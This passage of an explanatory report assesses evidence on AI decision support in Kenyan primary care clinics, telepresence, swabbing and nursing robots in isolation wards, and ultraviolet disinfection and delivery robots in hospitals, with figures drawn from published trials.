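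Timing may explain much of the contrast. The radiologists saw a suggestion while they were deciding, whereas a Penda officer gets an alert after writing down a decision. Penda found in early tests that officers had often explained the plan to the patient by then and felt awkward about taking it back. An alert after the decision protects against automation bias, but it is also easier to dismiss.

Pressing officers to comply more often would therefore carry some risk. If they had followed all 1,000 red alerts, they would have accepted 918 pieces of good advice and 42 of bad. The benefit outweighs the harm in ordinary times, but it might not with a disease that the model's instructions do not cover.

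Agweyu and colleagues also warn that clinicians who rely on such tools for a long time may lose skills. They cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, these doctors found precancerous growths in 22% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28% before. Early evidence from Penda suggests that officers there were learning instead. The share of visits in which they triggered a red alert at the first attempt fell from 45% to 35% over the 2025 Penda study. But they still had the tool, and some may have learned what to type to avoid a pop-up. A better test would be to switch AI Consult off for a few weeks and compare the officers' decisions with those from before they had it.

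### Eleven minutes a patient

The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes both with and without AI Consult, consistent with Njeri's estimate that her team may see five or six patients an hour. A closer look at the times suggests that consultations with the tool were very slightly longer. The difference was much larger in the 2025 study, where the median was 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without. At those speeds, an officer seeing patients for eight hours without a break would see about 29 with the tool and 37 without it. Most of the extra time went on visits with many alerts, as officers revised their notes or plans.

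Neither study counted how many patients officers saw per shift, but the consultation times don't suggest that the tool would raise the number. At best, it saved about as much staff time as it used, not counting the hours that Penda's managers spent on coaching. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who was not involved in the trial, told NPR that later tools might save time by drafting the officer's notes. AI Consult does not do this, and it encourages officers to write more.

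The model cost about four cents per patient, not including the record system, the software built around the model or the people who maintain it. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool.

About 60% of the trial's patients had a fever or an infection, the kinds of complaint an outbreak brings. But the clinics faced no epidemic surge, and the trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment. During a surge, officers would have even less time to reconsider a decision. A newly recruited nurse, though, might gain more from a second opinion than an experienced officer does. If decision support let nurses safely take over some of the officers' patients, clinics could treat more people. Neither Penda study tested this, because all the clinicians in both were clinical officers.

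### Horizon1000 and other programmes

Funders are already paying for AI tools in primary care, before there is proof that patients benefit. In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon1000, a $50 million programme to bring AI tools to 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. The tools will do much more than check notes, with GeekWire listing patient intake, triage, follow-up and referrals among their tasks. The programme will start in Rwanda and then expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, according to HLTH's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026).

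The organisers of Horizon1000 say they want to support health workers, not replace them, and hope to make care "if possible, twice as efficient" (quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*, 2026). No evidence from Penda supports a gain that large. Automating intake and follow-up might save more time than checking notes does, but the programme would have to measure this. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) still described a pilot and plans, and reported no results for patients or staff.

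*Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a smaller project in four Ugandan districts, where the output of an AI system for tracking illnesses with fever largely matched the judgement of village health workers. This result doesn't show whether patients' health improved. Agreement is reassuring if the workers are usually right, but a system that always agreed with them would never correct a mistake. The cases where they disagreed, and what happened to those patients, therefore matter most.

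In September 2026 the Gates Foundation committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Its chief executive, Mark Suzman, expects the sum to grow, but he also said that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

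## Can robots do bedside work in isolation wards?

AI Consult could check only what a Penda officer had seen, measured and typed. In an isolation ward, somebody in protective clothing has to enter the room to get that information, so engineers have tried sending a robot instead. Doctors can interview patients well enough through a robot, and some robots can take a usable nose or throat swab, though more slowly than a nurse. General nursing is much harder for robots. TRINA, a nursing robot developed after the West African Ebola epidemic, took about 95 times as long as a nurse.

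### How much the operator still does

In telepresence, the clinician steers the robot, which touches nothing. In full teleoperation, the operator also moves the robot's arms and hands while watching through its cameras. In shared control, software handles part of the movement. TRINA's software, for example, kept the robot's arms from hitting its body while the operator guided them. In supervised autonomy, a person starts the robot on a task, watches it do the whole task by itself, and can stop it. A fully autonomous robot would also have to detect its own mistakes, because nobody would be watching.

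One machine can combine several of these levels. Christoforou, Avgousti and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Upcoming Role for Nursing and Assistive Robotics* that if a telepresence robot can find its own way to the bed, the operator doesn't have to drive it. The doctor still handles all the conversation with the patient.

### Why touching is harder than talking

*Medical Robots for Infectious Diseases* reports that most nursing robots manage only basic jobs such as telepresence and delivering meals. Teleoperated robots rarely touched patients in Murphy's count of pandemic uses. Physical contact carries more risk than a video call, which a doctor can restart if the link fails. If a robot arm fails with a swab in someone's nose, the patient may bleed.

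Bodies vary, and a robot has to allow for that without pressing too hard. An ordinary factory arm moves to a programmed point and pushes with whatever force it takes to get there. If a patient's throat is a centimetre shallower than the program assumes, the arm keeps pushing. Haddadin, Wilhelm and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous swab robot for naso- and oropharyngeal COVID-19 screening*, describe a robot in Munich that avoids this by behaving like a spring with a shock absorber. Leaving out the terms for the arm's own motion, the force it applies is

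*F = K(x_d − x) + D(v_d − v)*

Here *x_d* and *x* are the swab's intended and actual positions, and *v_d* and *v* are its intended and actual speeds. *K* is the stiffness of the spring and *D* is the damping. Suppose *K* is 200 newtons per metre and the throat stops the swab 10 millimetres short of its target. Once the swab is at rest, the arm presses with 2 newtons, roughly the weight of an apple. With a spring a hundred times stiffer, it would press with 200 newtons.

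The Munich team used this softness to handle differences in anatomy. They programmed the path for a larger-than-normal head, so the swab would reach far enough in most people, and relied on the soft spring to limit the force in people with smaller heads. In 31 people, the peak force averaged 5.1 newtons and never exceeded 7.2.

However, the flexible joints and fingers that made TRINA safer for patients also made it less precise, and its hands could be about a centimetre off target. That error hardly matters when delivering a tray of food, but it is too large for finding a vein. Stiffer hardware would be more accurate but also more dangerous to the patient.

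A swabbing robot can also fail safely simply by stopping and letting the patient back away. In Munich, a plastic wall separated the arm from the patient, and only the flexible swab could reach the face through a small hole. Both the patient and the operator had to confirm each swab before it began. But stopping is not safe for every task. A robot that freezes while turning a patient on a ventilator leaves that patient in danger, and the nurse who has to step in may not be wearing protective clothing yet.

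### Interviews through a robot

Between April and August 2020, emergency staff at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used a four-legged robot for the easiest of these jobs, taking a medical history. A clinician steered the robot to the patient with a handheld controller and interviewed them by video through its tablet. *Assessment of the Acceptability and Feasibility of Using Mobile Robotic Systems* (Chai, Dadabhoy and colleagues, 2021) reports on 40 patients interviewed this way.

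In the study by Chai and colleagues, 37 of the 40 patients were satisfied with the robot, and 33 found the encounter as satisfactory as one in person. But every patient was medically stable, and the team recruited whoever was convenient to approach. The study had no comparison group, so patients compared the robot with visits they remembered or imagined. Several authors had a stake in the result, since their employers included Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot. The study measured acceptance, so it does not show whether clinicians missed symptoms or saved time.

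They also commissioned a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2020, asking how useful a robot would be for six hospital tasks:

| Task | Rated somewhat or extremely useful |
|---|---|
| Measuring vital signs without contact | 76% |
| Turning a patient in bed | 74% |
| Helping with a video interview | 66% |
| Taking a nose or mouth swab | 50% |
| Drawing blood | 42% |
| Placing a drip | 39% |

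People seem to have objected to needles more than to touch, since turning a patient ranked near the top. When respondents were asked about the same tasks during the pandemic, the share who thought a swabbing robot extremely useful rose from 19% to 24%. They saw no pictures or descriptions of robots, so their answers reflect general attitudes. Their preferences are also a poor guide to what is feasible. Turning a very sick patient takes strength and care with tubes, and TRINA's designers excluded lifting patients from the start.

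Health workers' attitudes are similar. In *Expectations and Perceptions of Healthcare Professionals for Robot Deployment in Hospital Environments*, Sierra Marín, Gomez-Vargas and colleagues (2021) surveyed 41 health professionals in Colombia and found that 82.9% had a positive view of robots in hospitals. The respondents also knew little about such robots, and fear of being replaced persisted. Their opinions could change quickly if a robot got in the way on a busy ward.

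Evidence that telepresence improves patients' health is weaker than evidence that patients accept it. In *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, Teng, Ding and See (2022) reviewed 33 studies, 21 of them on telepresence. They report that doctors responded up to 96% faster and that deaths or complications fell by 25% to 59%. The 25% and 59% figures both come from observational studies that the reviewers rated as only partly controlling for other differences. Only two of the review's seven randomised trials tested telepresence, with 140 and 20 participants.

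A real benefit is still plausible, because a specialist who appears through a robot within minutes at night can act sooner than one who has to drive in. But that benefit would come from the specialist's availability, and a fixed camera by the bed might achieve much of it. Most of these studies also took place in ordinary intensive care, where nurses stayed at the bedside, so they don't show how far a robot can reduce the number of people who enter a room in an isolation ward.

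### Measuring and examining from a distance

The Boston researchers later fitted the four-legged robot with cameras that measure vital signs (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *Mobile Robotic Platform for Contactless Vital Sign Monitoring*). An infrared camera measures forehead temperature. It also measures breathing from the patient's face mask, which warms as they breathe out and cools as they breathe in. Three other cameras record slight changes in skin colour with each heartbeat.

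| Measurement | Average error |
|---|---|
| Skin temperature | Up to 0.3 °C (1.3 °C before correcting for distance and room temperature) |
| Breathing rate, over 30 seconds | 1.6 breaths a minute |
| Breathing rate, over 10 seconds | 2.1 breaths a minute |
| Heart rate, over 10 seconds, within 2 metres | Under 8 beats a minute |

These errors are acceptable for a first look at a patient who is probably well, but less so near a threshold. The team counted a heart rate above 100 beats per minute as fast, so an error of 8 could make a normal rate of 95 look fast or a fast rate of 105 look normal. Skin temperature is only a rough guide to fever. Huang and colleagues tested temperature on six people and breathing on ten, too few to show how often the system makes large errors. The system did not measure blood oxygen, so someone would still have to put a clip on the patient's finger.

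*A Medical Assistive Robot for Telehealth Care During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes CareDo, a two-armed robot that doctors in Hangzhou used in an emergency intensive care unit with COVID-19 patients. Patients could start a video call by voice. An operator in a motion-capture suit moved the robot's arms to deliver medicine, food or a thermometer, but could not feel what the arms touched.

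CareDo's headline accuracy figures, 95% and 92.8%, are for recognising happy and neutral faces, not for measuring vital signs. The software was meant to alert doctors to patients in distress, but it recognised only four of the five sad faces and one of the two frightened ones. Of the 152 recorded expressions, 125 were neutral, so a program that labelled every face "neutral" would have been right 82% of the time. The team did not test the software on patients wearing masks.

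For examinations that require touch, a guided person may do better than a robot. *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025) compared ultrasound scans in which a distant expert steered a robot arm with scans in which the expert guided a helper holding the probe. Fifteen volunteers tried both methods on an artificial model of blood vessels. Scans averaged 225 seconds with the robot and 229 with the helper, but the robot's times varied about five times as much. The helper also pressed more gently and evenly, which matters for a patient's comfort. An ordinary clinic without a specialist should probably choose the helper, but in an isolation ward the helper is exposed to infection.

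### When a slower robot saves time

Some bedside work involves touching a machine rather than the patient. *Telerobotic Operation of Intensive Care Unit Ventilators* (2020) tested a small robot that operates a ventilator's controls while a respiratory therapist stays outside the room. Three routine changes took 109 seconds through the robot and 28 seconds by hand, but the time by hand rose to 271 seconds when it included putting on and taking off protective clothing.

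Changing protective clothing therefore adds 243 seconds per entry, and using the robot adds 81 seconds per ventilator, so the two methods take equal time at three ventilators. The robot saves almost three minutes if a therapist would otherwise go in to adjust one ventilator, but working by hand is faster if the therapist can adjust four in a row without changing clothes. This assumes that every ventilator has its own robot and that nothing else needs doing in the room. A manufacturer could avoid the problem more simply by building ventilators that staff can control from outside.

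The same calculation applies to any robot that is slower than a person but needs no protective clothing. It favours using robots when staff would enter for only one brief job, and using staff when they can do a whole round in the same clothes.

### Nose and throat swabs

Swabbing suits a robot better than most tasks that involve touch, because it is short, follows much the same path in everyone and can stop at any moment. In Taiwan, a robot scanned each person's face and used the distance from nostril to ear to estimate how deep to go. It then slid the swab to the back of the nose and rotated it for 10 seconds. The robot ran only while a technician in a separate cabin kept a foot on a pedal.

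In *Comparison of the safety, effectiveness, and usability of swab robot*, Yu, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) compared 40 people swabbed by a robot with 40 swabbed by medical staff. The robot succeeded on the first attempt with 37 people, and the staff with all 40. Participants chose their group after watching a video, so anyone afraid of the robot could avoid it. The manufacturer provided the robot and employed one of the authors.

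Researchers have tested several other swab robots. *A study on the performance and cost-effectiveness of robots* (Chi, Tu and colleagues, 2022) reports on one in Shenzhen. The same hospital group later tried a different model, according to *New generation sampling robot debuts in Luohu* (Chen, 2022). Li, Guo and Liu tested a throat-swab robot on 20 healthy people. The Munich robot swabbed both the nose and throat.

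| Robot | People or samples | Success | Sample quality | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, nose | 40 people | 92.5% at first attempt | All valid | 201 seconds (29 by hand) |
| Munich, nose and throat | 31 people | 87% without repeating a step | Same results as by hand | 108 seconds |
| Shenzhen, nose, 2021 | 64 people | – | 96.9% valid (98.9% by hand) | 90 seconds (36 by hand) |
| Shenzhen, nose, 2022 | 634 samples | 85% at first attempt, 92% by the second | – | – |
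| Li, Guo and Liu, throat | 20 people | 95% | 97% valid | – |

The 2021 Shenzhen times come from the hourly rates that Chi and colleagues assumed in their costing. The largest trial in the table had the lowest first-attempt success rate, which suggests that the small trials may overstate success. If 8% of people still have no sample after two attempts, a nurse has to be available to swab them.

A swab can also count as "valid" with little material on it. Laboratories check a swab by counting how many rounds of copying they need before they detect human genetic material. Each round roughly doubles the material, so a swab that needs fewer rounds picked up more. In Taiwan, where the limit for a valid swab was 35 rounds, the robot's samples needed 30.9 on average and the manual ones 28.0, so the robot's swabs carried less than a seventh as much. In Shenzhen the averages were 25.3 and 23.0, so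 the robot collected about a fifth as much as nurses who rotated the swab for the same time.

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the robot's gentler movement and say that it had no practical effect. That is probably true for people with plenty of virus in their noses, but early in an infection there may be very little, and a thinner sample could miss it. The Munich comparison provides almost no evidence about missed cases. The robot's results agreed with the manual ones in all 31 people, but only one of them was infected.

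Yu and colleagues argue that the robot is faster once the 222 seconds for putting on protective clothing are included, which brings the manual time to 251 seconds. This holds only if staff put on new clothing for every person. If a nurse swabs two people in one set, the nurse needs 280 seconds and the robot 402. In Shenzhen, Chi and colleagues assumed that staff used three sets a day while taking 1,200 samples, so each set would cover about 400 swabs and dressing would add little time to each. Yu and colleagues accept that swabbing by hand is better for mass screening.

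The Munich robot worked without anyone steering it, but two or three employees still ran the station. One or two helped the person being tested and started the robot, while another handled samples and hygiene. When the team set up a station in a Munich museum in 2023, all 21 participants said they had needed the operator's help. Haddadin and colleagues report that one trained person can now run two stations, and they hope to raise that to five. Their estimate of more than 300 tests per robot per day assumes that the robot runs around the clock.

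Chi and colleagues calculated that their robot would become cheaper than manual sampling after 455 days. They compared a robot taking 960 samples a day with staff taking 1,200, and part of the robot's apparent saving comes from using fewer swab tubes. Without that saving, the robot would break even after about 650 days. They also included no wages for anyone to supervise the robot and assumed that people would come for tests all night.

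Patients coped well with being swabbed by a machine. In a group of 64 in Shenzhen, 48% had been afraid beforehand, mainly of bleeding or a malfunction, but afterwards 86% said it had been no worse than a manual swab. None had a nosebleed or serious injury, though 64 people are too few to rule out rare injuries.

### TRINA and the ordinary work of nursing

Swabbing is one movement, but a nurse on an isolation ward does dozens of different jobs in an hour. Engineers at Duke University built TRINA, the Tele-Robotic Intelligent Nursing Assistant, to attempt this wider range of work. They put a two-armed industrial robot on a wheeled base, with three-fingered hands, several cameras and a screen for talking to the patient. The parts cost less than $75,000. An operator in another room controlled the robot with a game controller and a pair of devices that track hand movements.

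For *Development of a Tele-Nursing Mobile Manipulator for Remote Care-giving in Quarantine Areas*, Li, Moran and colleagues (2017) compiled a list of 26 common nursing tasks by working with nurse educators and following nurses at work. An expert operator then tried the tasks with the robot in a simulated hospital room, usually three times each. An experienced nurse did the same tasks in a mask, goggles and two layers of gloves, which made the comparison fairer to the robot.

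The operator completed every part of 19 tasks at least once:

| TRINA could | TRINA could not |
|---|---|
| Serve food, drinks and medicine | Open sterile packaging |
| Push a cart, a walker or a patient transfer bed | Fill or dispose of a syringe |
| Collect supplies and open drawers | Connect a drip or hang a new bag |
| Hand over a blood-pressure cuff | Use either of two thermometers |
| Remove dirty linen and a urine container | Change a suction container |

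Even on the tasks it could do, the robot succeeded in only 78% of attempts and took about 95 times as long as the nurse. At that rate, a 20-second job would take it about half an hour. Pushing the transfer bed took it nearly 26 minutes.

If dressing and undressing take 243 seconds, as in the ventilator study, TRINA would save time only on jobs that a nurse finishes in under three seconds. Ebola clothing takes longer, but even at half an hour per entry, the limit would be 19 seconds. A newer web page from the research group, *The Tele-Robotic Intelligent Nursing Assistant (TRINA)* by Zhu, Correia Marques and colleagues, reports that the robot was only 20 times slower than a nurse in the 2017 tests. The original paper is the better source for its own timings, but even at 20 times slower, the limit with 243 seconds of dressing and undressing would be only 13 seconds.

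TRINA's failures matter even more than its speed. It could not handle needles and drips, which is particularly dangerous work for nurses because Ebola spreads through blood and other body fluids. It could take away soiled linen and containers, which would remove some risk. But it had a power cord, was not waterproof and needed flat floors, so the raised thresholds in Ebola treatment units would have stopped it. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a field hospital would be harder and decided to design for urban hospitals first.

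The operator also struggled to know which camera to watch, to judge how the hand was turned, and to tell without a sense of touch when it had made contact. Better controls can help. Zhu and colleagues report that a later version, AVATRINA, came fourth in an international competition for robot avatars, and that people without training could use it for complex tasks. Completing a competition course is good evidence that the robot is easier to control, but it doesn't show that the robot can connect a drip in a sick person's arm.

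The group also wants software to take over routine movements. *Customizing Semi Autonomous Nursing Robots Using Human Expertise* sets a target of 95% reliability for each basic movement. If failures were independent, a job made up of five such movements would succeed only 77% of the time, and the operator would have to notice and fix the failures.

Other robots described in 2026 add some of the abilities that TRINA lacked. *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* describes a robot that steers itself around a ward and has sensors to recognise falls and measure heart rate without contact. *Intrinsic Force–Temperature Self-Decoupling Enables Human-like Tactile Sensing in a Soft Ionic Skin* describes a robot with touch-sensitive skin that took a volunteer's pulse, measuring 78 beats a minute at rest and 92 after exercise. It also gave a "body temperature"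 of about 34 °C, which is normal for skin but would be alarming as an internal temperature. A sense of touch would help with the jobs TRINA failed at, but taking a healthy volunteer's pulse in a laboratory is a much easier test than opening a sterile bag.

### What staff avoid and what they take on

The case for all these robots is that they protect staff, but the trials in Boston, Hangzhou, Munich, Taiwan and Shenzhen did not measure staff infections. They were almost certainly too small to detect a difference. If 1% of ward staff became infected in a month and a robot halved that, a trial would need about 4,700 workers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within the month.

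A hospital could more easily count how often people enter the rooms of infectious patients, with and without the robot. Fewer entries should mean less exposure, but a robot that delivers lunch does not prevent an entry if a nurse still comes in to change a drip and could have brought the lunch. Robots on isolation wards also cannot prevent infections elsewhere, such as in the ordinary clinics where some West African health workers probably caught Ebola.

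Robots that move between patients can carry infection. *Progress in robotics for combating infectious diseases* (Gao, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) lists decontamination among the basic requirements and notes that the coronavirus can stay active on surfaces for up to 72 hours. In Boston, staff wiped the robot with ethanol after each patient. In Munich, they disinfected the station, robot and chair and changed the disposable parts, which took two to four minutes, longer than the average swab. Someone has to do this cleaning and may need protective clothing. Leaving a robot in one room avoids much of the work but means buying one for every room.

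Breakdowns create similar problems. The Boston robot kept losing its signal in early tests because patients' phones and other devices crowded the wireless bands, and the team had to install a different radio system. A technical fault still prevented one of the 41 consenting patients from taking part. In an emergency department, a clinician can walk over to help, but if a robot stops inside an Ebola unit, or drops a cup it can't pick up, somebody has to put on protective gear and go in, which causes the exposure the robot was supposed to prevent.

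The loss of human contact is harder to measure. Teng and colleagues found that patients did not think doctors cared less when they appeared on a robot's screen. In Chile, psychologists used a telepresence robot called Pudu to talk to isolated COVID-19 patients, who responded well. Families could also visit through it. The robot gave these patients more company, because they often would have had no visit otherwise. Replacing most of a nurse's visits with robots would be different, because those visits may be the only times in the day when anyone touches the patient. The number of times someone enters the room each day therefore measures both the risk to staff and the company the patient gets.

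## Do cleaning and delivery robots prevent infections or save staff time?

Disinfecting an empty room or carrying a box takes far less skill than swabbing a throat, so these jobs should suit robots better than bedside work. Hospitals have tested ultraviolet machines in randomised trials. The machines kill bacteria on the surfaces their light reaches. One large trial found that they also prevented some infections, but a later trial that compared them with a sham machine found no benefit. Delivery robots save staff some walking, but few studies have measured the work they create.

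### How ultraviolet light disinfects a room

Disinfection machines use ultraviolet-C (UV-C), short-wavelength light that damages the genetic material of bacteria and viruses so they cannot multiply. The effect depends on the dose, which is the light's intensity multiplied by the exposure time. Intensity falls with the square of the distance, so a surface twice as far away needs four times as long.

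Suppose a lamp delivers 2 milliwatts per square centimetre at 1 metre, and the target dose is 14 millijoules per square centimetre. That is the top of the range needed to kill 99.99% of various growing bacteria, according to Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of ultraviolet–C robots in isolation room disinfection*. One milliwatt for one second is one millijoule, so the time in seconds is 14 divided by the intensity:

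| Distance | Intensity (mW/cm²) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 2.0 | 7 seconds |
| 2 metres | 0.5 | 28 seconds |
| 3 metres | 0.22 | 63 seconds |
| 4 metres | 0.125 | 112 seconds |

This assumes a small lamp and a clean surface facing it with nothing in between. Real lamps are often tall tubes, and the intensity near a tube falls more slowly with distance.

On these figures, distance is a manageable problem. Shade is much worse, as Chen and colleagues found when they measured the light reaching 270 surfaces in isolation rooms at a hospital in Taichung, Taiwan. The robot shone for five minutes on each side of the bed:

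| Surface | Median dose (mJ/cm²) | Bacterial colonies per cm², before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch | 339 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Call bell | 330 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Bedside table | 6 | 1.04 | 0.16 |
| Telephone | 6 | 2.08 | 0.44 |
| TV remote control | 6 | 2.71 | 0.82 |

The typical telephone received light so slowly that it would have needed 23 minutes to reach 14 millijoules. Another 19% of the surfaces received no measurable light. The median bacterial count fell by about 90%, but bacteria still grew from 57% of surfaces, down from 83%. Chen and colleagues write that every surface the light reached got enough to kill 99.99% of bacteria, but a dose of 6 millijoules is only partway up their own range.

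Dirt may also have shielded some bacteria, because the hospital ran the robot before anyone wiped the room. The hospital chose this order so that cleaners would enter a less contaminated room. This is a sensible aim in an epidemic, but the study did not measure whether fewer cleaners became infected.

To reach shaded surfaces, some ultraviolet machines stay on until enough light has reflected off the walls. A reflected dose of 22 millijoules took about 45 minutes in *Evaluation of an automated ultraviolet radiation device for decontamination of Clostridium difficile* (Nerandzic, Cadnum and colleagues, 2010).

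### The BETR-D trial

The best evidence that ultraviolet light prevents infections comes from BETR-D (Benefits of Enhanced Terminal Room Disinfection), a trial in nine hospitals in the southeastern United States between 2012 and 2014 (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, *Enhanced terminal room disinfection and acquisition and infection caused by multidrug-resistant organisms*). "Terminal" disinfection is the cleaning between one patient and the next. Each hospital used four methods for seven months each, in random order, in rooms that a patient with one of four bacteria had just left. These bacteria included MRSA and VRE, which resist important antibiotics, and *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. The researchers then counted how many of the next occupants picked up the same bacterium.

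| Method | Patients | Cases | Cases per 10,000 days in the room | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4,916 | 115 | 51.3 | – |
| Standard and UV | 5,178 | 76 | 33.9 | 0.70 (0.50–0.98) |
| Bleach | 5,438 | 101 | 41.6 | 0.85 (0.69–1.04) |
| Bleach and UV | 5,863 | 131 | 45.6 | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |

Adding ultraviolet light to standard cleaning cut the risk by 30%, preventing roughly one case for every 115 patients. Nearly half of the trial's cases were people who carried the bacterium but were not ill from it.

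The last row of the table is hard to reconcile with the second. If the light itself prevented infections, adding it to bleach should have helped too, but patients in those rooms did no better than patients in rooms cleaned with bleach alone. *C. difficile* infections did not change either. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the trial was too small to detect some real benefits. The 30% may also be partly luck, because they did not adjust for making several comparisons.

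The trial could have understated the benefit of UV. Staff cleaned about 90% of the surfaces that researchers checked, whereas earlier studies found that hospitals typically miss about half, so the UV light had less contamination left to remove. Staff also switched on the machine for only 55% of the patients in the group with standard cleaning and UV, according to records. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only those patients, which suggests that the untreated rooms were not diluting a large effect.

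The trial reports that cleaning took about four minutes longer with ultraviolet light, but Duke Health, the lead researchers' institution, says it adds at least 30 minutes. The trial's figure is a median and probably includes rooms where nobody used the machine. A hospital that treats 40 rooms a day at 30 minutes each loses 20 hours of bed time, which matters in a surge even if the cleaner can do other work meanwhile.

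### Later trials

A further BETR-D analysis covered all patients in the hospitals, not only the next person in a treated room. Across 314,610 admissions, the risk of picking up one of the four bacteria was 11% lower when hospitals added UV to standard cleaning, with a confidence interval from 21% lower to no change (*Effectiveness of targeted enhanced terminal room disinfection on hospital-wide acquisition and infection* (2018)).

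BETR-D had no sham machine, so doctors could have known which method was in use and ordered tests differently. *Lowering the Acquisition of Multidrug-Resistant Organisms (MDROs) With Pulsed-xenon (LAMP) Study* (2024) avoided this problem by using a sham. On 15 wards in two hospitals, staff finished each terminal cleaning with either a flashing xenon lamp or the sham. Among 25,732 patients, there were 3.49 infections per 1,000 patient-days with the real lamp and 3.17 with the sham. The interval runs from 6% fewer infections to 29% more, so a large benefit from this type of lamp is unlikely. A small benefit is still possible, since the interval overlaps slightly with BETR-D's hospital-wide result.

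A third randomised trial, *Ultraviolet-C Light Evaluation as Adjunct Disinfection to Remove Multidrug-Resistant Organisms*, used ultraviolet light in five cancer and transplant units, both daily and at discharge. It found no fall in VRE or *C. difficile*.

Other studies are more favourable. *The Efficacy of UV-C Disinfection in Decreasing Hospital-Acquired Infections and Bioburden* (Zvi, Neely and colleagues, 2026) linked ultraviolet light to fewer resistant infections on a burns ward in Melbourne. But according to the review *Environmental Disinfection in Long-Term Care Facilities*, most of the supportive hospital studies had weak designs, such as comparing infections before and after a machine arrived. Staff at a hospital that buys a machine because of concern about infections may also start washing their hands more carefully, which could explain some of the improvement. The randomised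 trials deserve more weight, and they suggest ultraviolet light prevents few infections in hospitals that already clean well.

### A robot that drives itself

The machine does not have to be an autonomous robot. In BETR-D, cleaning staff placed a lamp beside the bathroom and turned it on. A self-driving robot could disinfect more effectively by stopping at several positions, which reduces both the distance to surfaces and the shadowed areas. A person can also move a wheeled lamp, but has to switch it off and re-enter the room each time.

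Herrera, Roca and colleagues (2024) tested such a robot for ten months in a Barcelona hospital (*Performance of an Autonomous Sanitary Sterilisation Ultraviolet Machine (ASSUM) on terminal disinfection*). It stopped for a minute at each of six to eight points around each bed or operating table. Every light sensor within a metre of its path received at least 500 millijoules per square centimetre, a very large dose by the standards above.

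Technicians spent two months mapping rooms and programming routes before the robotic disinfection lamp could start work, and a trained technician managed it throughout. It drove itself in 226 of 336 runs in operating theatres. In intensive care, the unit most like an epidemic ward, its operator had to steer it in 89% of 103 runs because rooms were small and objects blocked the way.

The robot clearly reduced bacteria. In intensive care, the average count on a test plate fell from 4.57 colonies after manual cleaning to 0.27 after the robot's light was used. But new resistant bacteria appeared in patients' clinical samples about as often as in the previous year, at 39.4 and 38.4 per 10,000 patient-days. The infection rate after surgery fell from 8.7% to 7.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

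One explanation is that nearly all the bacteria on those plates normally live on skin and in mouths, so killing them would not prevent many infections. Patients also pick up bacteria from staff's hands and from equipment, and a new patient starts contaminating the room on arrival. However, the intensive-care comparison had just 12 cases in one year and 14 in the next, so Herrera and colleagues could have missed a modest benefit.

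### Airborne viruses and body fluids

The trials all counted bacteria, so they can't show how many COVID-19 or Ebola infections an ultraviolet robot would prevent. That number probably differs between the two diseases.

COVID-19 spreads mainly through the air, so a nurse is most likely to catch it from a patient by breathing the same air. Disinfecting the room with a robot after the patient has left doesn't prevent that. Chen and colleagues cite a study of China's temporary COVID-19 hospitals in which contamination fell from 48% of surfaces and 13% of protective clothing to zero after staff added ultraviolet light to their cleaning. That should make removing the clothing safer, but it doesn't show that infections fell. Early in the pandemic, Cresswell and Sheikh (2020), in *Can Disinfection Robots Reduce the Risk of Transmission of SARS-CoV-2*, found no studies of whether these robots worked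 against the virus and judged the existing models unlikely to help much.

Ultraviolet light may be more useful against airborne viruses when it treats the air rather than surfaces. American guidelines recommend it mainly for this purpose, with lamps inside ventilation ducts or near the ceiling. These lamps can run while patients are in the room, and they don't need to navigate.

With Ebola, surfaces soiled by body fluids are a more direct danger. But the light works worst on these surfaces, because it cannot penetrate or remove a pool of blood. Someone in protective clothing has to clean up the spill first, which is the dangerous part of the job. A robot could then reduce the remaining contamination, if the treatment unit has reliable power and floors the robot can cross.

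### What delivery robots save

In *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024) recorded 1,830 transports by nurses over seven days in two rural Bavarian clinics. That is an upper limit on the trips a robot might take over, since some will have been urgent or combined with a visit to a patient.

A delivery robot can save time for one group of staff while adding work for another. Teng and colleagues' review of robots in critical care describes a hospital where pharmacy staff loaded a robotic cart called TUG and nurses unloaded it. The pharmacy handled orders 30% faster, and its technicians spent 7.2 fewer hours on deliveries. But nurses were unhappy because they now had to sort and store the medicines, which the technicians used to do. In an epidemic, shifting this work to nurses is a bad idea because they are usually the scarcer staff. The estimated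 saving was $14,100 a year, much less than a full-time salary. TUG did not carry urgent or controlled drugs, and faults with its power supply and cart sometimes stopped it from working.

Most of the figures reported for Moxi, a newer delivery robot with an arm, are weaker evidence than they seem. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, describe a pilot in which it delivered medicines four times faster than staff, but the figure for staff was anecdotal. The robot also travelled 298 miles, but distance is a poor measure of help because some trips may be ones that no nurse would have made. By contrast, they cite a reduction of 32 minutes per eight-hour shift in the time spent preparing and dispensing medicines with stationary automated cabinets.

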